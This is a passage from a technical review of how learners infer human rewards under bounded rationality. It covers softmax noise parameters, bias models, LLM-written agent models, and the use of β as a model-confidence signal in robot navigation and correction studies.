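The gains were small with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. When the budget depended on players' skill, the budget model identified the colour 84.0% of the time and the softmax model 83.9%. When it depended on the difficulty of the round, the figures were 82.7% and 83.5%. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.6% to 43.8% for a model that instead adjusted how much players relied on their first instincts. The inferred chess budgets were still informative, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. But both models assumed that the players wanted to win, so the chess results do not show that inferring a budget helps to infer a reward.

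People can also save effort by relying on routines. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone who only considers walking or taking a taxi, although borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster. An ordinary learner might infer that the person enjoys sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan's learner models the person as choosing among whole routines and single actions by a softmax with a fixed β, and sums the probabilities of all combinations that could have produced the observed moves. In tests on Wikispeedia, a game of clicking from one Wikipedia article to another, it predicted players' goals better than standard Bayesian IRL did.

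The number of combinations can grow exponentially, so the method is hard to extend to larger problems. It also adds a new source of error, because a learner that assumes someone takes taxis out of habit may fail to infer that the person likes them.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect choice

*Human irrationality* shows that a bias can even help the learner infer the reward, if the learner models the bias correctly. A biased person may behave differently under rewards that would all lead an optimal person to behave in the same way.

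In one of the study's examples, a simulated driver merges into traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much they care about speed. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same unless they care a lot about speed, in which case they go off the road to overtake the car in front. Because the short-sighted driver's route depends on how much they care about speed, it reveals more about what they want, even though they drive worse.

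*Mutual information* measures how much a policy π reveals about the reward parameters θ:

$$I(\theta;\pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi)$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty before it knows the policy, and the second is its average uncertainty afterwards. With four possible rewards, the driver who planned seven steps ahead provided only 0.004 units of information. The driver who planned three steps ahead provided 0.696, about as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

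The study found a similar effect beyond the driver example, in small random environments where it tested eight departures from optimal choice, including softmax noise, at various strengths. Given 30 observed moves, seven of the eight were, at some strength, more informative about the reward than optimal behaviour. Many other settings, especially the extreme ones, were less informative, so a bias is not generally helpful.

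The benefit depends on having the right model. Suppose one prize is nearby and another is far away, and a short-sighted person who can see only the nearby prize goes to it. The nearby prize is worth 1 and the distant one 4, but the learner initially assigns equal probability to this and the reverse. If it assumes a softmax with β = 10 and ignores the cost of walking, a single trip reduces the probability of the truth from one half to about one in ten trillion. A learner that correctly models the person as short-sighted keeps that probability at one half, because the person would have gone to the nearby prize in either case.

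In the study, a learner that treated biased people as softmax choosers could therefore end up further from the truth than its prior was, which is worse than making no inference at all. The high assumed β probably caused part of the harm.

A model of a person's bias does not have to be exact to be useful. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed softmax noise. A learner also did better when it confused a fixed planning horizon with heavy discounting, which are both forms of short-sightedness. However, the people in these tests were all simulated, and each had only one bias. No one has yet shown that learners get the same benefit with real people, who have several biases at once.

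### Agent models written by language models

All these models require someone to write down the possible goals, the rules of the environment and the causes of error. Some recent systems, which differ in whether they keep the softmax, give part of this work to a language model.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) keep softmax noise in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*. A language model reads a description of a scene and writes a program for the environment, including the agent's possible goals, beliefs and costs. It also converts images into positions and actions. A separate program then does the Bayesian inference with a softmax over estimated action values. The formula has no β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1, so the size of the rewards and costs determines how reliably the agent appears to choose the best action.

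This system matched people's judgements better than the language models it was compared with, including OpenAI's o3, on tasks such as the food trucks and variations of the gem maze. The match was much worse when Ying and colleagues skipped the Bayesian calculation and had the language model estimate the answers from the same program. The language model therefore helped by describing the situation, and the account of human error stayed as simple as before.

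*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) replaces the softmax with estimates from GPT-4o. GPT-4o proposes 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. The system then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. In one test, a person walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one. The system assigned a 48% probability to the hypothesis that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican, while GPT-4o assigned it 1% when asked directly.

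The system in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) also takes its action probabilities from a language model. It correctly answered 81.3% of questions about the goals and beliefs of people in simulated homes, compared with 93.0% for human participants. The β in its training formula controls how sharply training separates good answers from bad ones, not how rational the observed person is.

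Researchers still use the softmax rule. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, train a neural network to infer beliefs and desires from the paths of simulated pedestrians. They compare it with an inverse-planning model that uses a softmax with β tuned on separate data. Because the pedestrians take nearly the shortest routes, Doering and colleagues treat the softmax model's performance as close to the best possible in that setting.

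Taking probabilities from a language model could solve the problem of the smoker. A language model trained on text about addiction may correctly estimate that someone who wants to quit will still smoke on most days. But its estimates have to be very accurate, because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities across observations, so even small errors compound. Suppose people smoke on 95% of days whether or not they want to quit, but the language model estimates 90% for those who want to quit and 95% for the others. After a typical year of observations, a learner that started from even odds will give odds of about 450 to 1 that a smoker has no wish to quit, although the behaviour contains no evidence either way.

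## Can a low fitted parameter warn that the model is wrong?

In the maze experiments, the fixed-goal model M1 needed a low β because it could not represent an actor who changed goals. Some roboticists use this effect by having robots re-estimate β as they work. If the estimate drops, the robot treats its model of the person as unreliable and acts more cautiously. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) therefore calls β *model confidence*. It measures how well the model currently explains the person's behavior, so it can be low even when the person is perfectly rational.

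### Updating the goal and β together

Like the learner in the corridor that did not know how careful the walker was, the robot keeps a joint belief over β and the goal. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule after each step.

Suppose someone stands in an open hall, with a café 10 metres to the east and a library 10 metres to the west. They take one-metre steps north, south, east or west. As in Fisac and colleagues' model, the value of a step is the negative of the sum of its length and the remaining straight-line distance to the goal. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two goals, and equal probability to β = 0.1 and β = 2.

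| Observed steps | Probability that β is 2 | Probability of the café | Prediction for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | East or west more likely than north or south |
| Three east | 0.94 | 0.98 | East, with probability 0.76 |
| Three north | 0.03 | 0.50 | All four directions between 0.24 and 0.26 |

A first step north has a probability of 0.10 at β = 2 and 0.25 at β = 0.1, whichever goal the person has. The steps north therefore lower the robot's estimate of β but don't change the odds between the goals. When that estimate is low, the robot also learns little about the goal from later steps.

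Fisac and colleagues move the belief about β slightly back towards uniform between observations, so that older steps count for less. Without this, a long direct walk would make the robot so confident in its estimate of β that it would react slowly when the person changed direction.

The robot still predicts poorly after three steps north, since most people would expect a fourth. A low β stops the robot from relying on the two goals it knows, but doesn't add the missing goal to its model.

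### A flying robot and a coffee spill

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations where a small quadcopter had to cross the same space. People walked at about 1 metre per second, but the quadcopter flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second in each direction, so it had to plan ahead. It rejected any route on which the predicted probability of a collision at some point exceeded 1%. One version estimated β from about ten possible values, and two others used fixed values, one at 0.05 and the other at 10.

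| What the person did | Closest distance to the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Walked straight to a known goal | Similar for all three versions | Similar for all three |
| Walked around a coffee spill the robot did not know about | Greatest with estimated β | Shortest with estimated β |
| Visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with estimated β |

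Surprisingly, the version with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people at the coffee spill than the version that estimated β, possibly because a very low β predicts that people will wander aimlessly and so not get far. After 16 one-metre steps in random directions, a person is typically about 4 metres from where they started, while someone walking straight is 16 metres away. A low β widens the prediction around the person's current position but may still miss where they are going.

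The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter. The two fixed values of β were also extreme, and a fixed value near 1 would have been a harder comparison. The approach is still in use, for example in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), which is about making such predictions faster.

### Corrections that a robot arm cannot interpret

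*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their body, and the push also lowers it a little. If the robot's reward has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, the robot will learn to carry cups lower.

To detect such cases, the robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

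$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two, and the only feature is height, which only the downward part of a push affects. If the person pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, the estimate of β is 2 / (2 × (25 − 9)), or about 0.06. If they push 1 unit sideways instead of 4, the estimate is 1. The more effort the person puts into something the known features don't measure, the lower the estimate is.

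The robot then converts this estimate into a probability that the correction concerned a feature in its model, and it hardly changes its reward if that probability is low. It bases the conversion on corrections from 12 people whom the experimenters had told what to correct. In that data, estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot's model included the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

In the main study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each person used a version of the robot that estimated β and a version that learned fully from every push. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for what the person was trying to correct. In those tasks, estimating β led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), measured as the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path. Regret did not differ significantly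 in the other tasks. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on understanding or completing the task, which is reasonable because ignoring a push it cannot interpret does not help the robot do what the person wanted.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint belief over nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and 19 sets of reward weights for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Every set of weights has length 1, which fixes the scale. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table in four scenarios.

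| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from a laptop | Yes | High β for the right weights in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β, with no weights clearly favoured |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for the laptop weights in some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a single demonstration, but right from all twelve |

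The first two scenarios support using β as a warning, but the last two show how it can mislead. In the third, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot was confident in the wrong reward. In the fourth, the feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best demonstration was to push the cup straight down and then move it just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, which was a sensible way to do the task, but the robot treated it as noise.

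### Why β is not enough

A low β can have several causes, and the right response depends on which one it is.

| Cause of a low β | Useful response |
|---|---|
| The person is careless | Collect more examples, so that the mistakes average out |
| A goal or feature is missing | Add it to the candidates |
| The person has a false belief | Find out what they believe and reinterpret their actions |
| The task is hard to demonstrate | Ask for easier feedback, such as comparisons |

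Confusing these causes can make the problem worse. If the true goal is missing from those the robot considers, collecting more examples of the same kind may only make it more certain of the closest wrong goal. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong noise model.

A high β doesn't guarantee that the model is right, either. A high β and a liking for smoking fit the smoker's daily cigarette almost perfectly. Freedman and colleagues point out that an error in the learner's list of options is easy to detect when the person chooses something that isn't on it, and that the robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. But if the list contains the person's choice and lacks some of the alternatives they rejected, the choice doesn't reveal the error. In their simulations, missing alternatives of this kind tended to make the learner more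 confident than it would have been with the right list.

The warning also becomes less likely as the set of candidate rewards grows. With three features, few rewards can explain a push away from the body. A neural network that can represent almost any reward will probably fit one that explains the push, so β need not be low. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem that only more varied data can reduce.

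### Checking the model's predictions

A *posterior predictive check* tests the model more directly. The learner draws rewards and values of β from its posterior, simulates behaviour from each draw, and checks whether the real behaviour looks typical of the simulations. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a failed check may mean either that the model is wrong or that the program computed the posterior inaccurately. Passing the check is not enough to validate the model, and the result depends on which summary of the behaviour the learner compares.

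In the hall example, the result of the check depends on which summary of the steps it compares. Suppose the person takes ten steps north and the learner concludes that β is 0, so all four directions are equally likely. The model passes a check on the average log-probability of the steps, because at β = 0 every ten-step path has the same probability. But it fails a check on the number of different directions, since ten random steps would all go the same way only about once in 260,000 walks. A careless person's steps should scatter, so this failure is evidence that the person has a destination that the model leaves out.

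For comparisons, the learner can fit scores to some of the choices and predict the rest. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) tests Bradley-Terry scores in this way, against a baseline that uses the observed frequency for each pair. It counts a warning if the baseline predicts new comparisons better. The other three warnings are a poor overall fit, a large error on a single pair, and circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Two or more warnings lead to the label "likely misspecified".

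Such a test could detect the problem with the apple and the pear, where the best single values predict that the person takes an apple over nothing 92% of the time instead of 95%. With 1,000 choices of each kind, the prediction for the apple is wrong by about four standard errors. With 100, it is wrong by just over one, which could easily be chance. The lunch and insurance choices, which a single β fits exactly, would pass the test no matter how many there were.

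### Looking at where the errors occur

If a person is equally careless everywhere, their errors should occur about as often as the softmax predicts in every state. An error rate above the prediction in only a few states suggests that something specific is missing there. Raw error counts are not enough to show this, because the softmax predicts more errors where the options are nearly equal.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions that look like errors because the records are incomplete. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the records omit blood pressure. Ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

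The method first fits an ordinary reward to all the behaviour. It then keeps that reward fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments for each episode that make the actions look nearly optimal. In one simulation, an agent turned left or right in a central area according to information hidden from the learner. Ordinary IRL predicted almost every action elsewhere but only 67.9% of those in that area, and the adjustments were concentrated there. They averaged 1.2 in size when one hidden fact controlled the turns and 2.7 when two independent facts did.

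Benac and colleagues also analysed intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. The average adjustment was 13.7 when the learner was given only the time, 13.6 when they added variables that predicted little, and 5.6 with all the recorded variables. With all the variables, the adjustments raised the share of actions the model matched from 63% to 89%. That improvement is weak evidence that information was missing, because the method can fit up to 120 extra numbers to each patient's stay. The method also assumes that the clinicians acted almost optimally, so careless treatment would look like missing information.

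### Comparing models and asking the person

A failed check may give little indication of how to repair the model (*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, 2025). One option is to compare the marginal likelihoods of several possible repairs, as Baker and colleagues did for the mazes.

In the hall, the learner could compare its two-goal model with one that adds a third destination, 10 metres to the north. If all the goals in a model are equally likely at first, three steps north are about 12 times as probable under the larger model. Three steps east are only 0.69 times as probable, because the larger model assigns a third of its prior probability to a destination that does not explain them. The comparison therefore favours a new goal only when the behaviour supports it. But the learner can only compare models that someone has thought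 of, and it cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour.

In such cases the robot can ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee and passes the laptop at widely varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Their model gives every feature its own β:

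$$P(\tau \mid \theta,\beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where φᵢ(τ) is the value of feature i along path τ and θᵢ is its weight. If the product of βᵢ and θᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations cannot show whether the person was inattentive or indifferent.

The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It estimates how much variation to expect from simulated paths that either pursue or ignore each feature. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it assumes a high β for that feature.

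Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. After the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test paths. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. These changes are small, and the 0.021 improvement includes the effect of the higher assumed β.

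The study tested the robot's question more than its ability to detect doubtful features, because the experimenters made sure the robot always named the right feature. They had also told participants to care about all the features, so nobody was indifferent to any of them. Outside the laboratory, the robot would have to find the doubtful features itself, and it would miss some. For example, someone who misjudges distances and always passes too close to the laptop shows little variation, so the robot would have no reason to ask.
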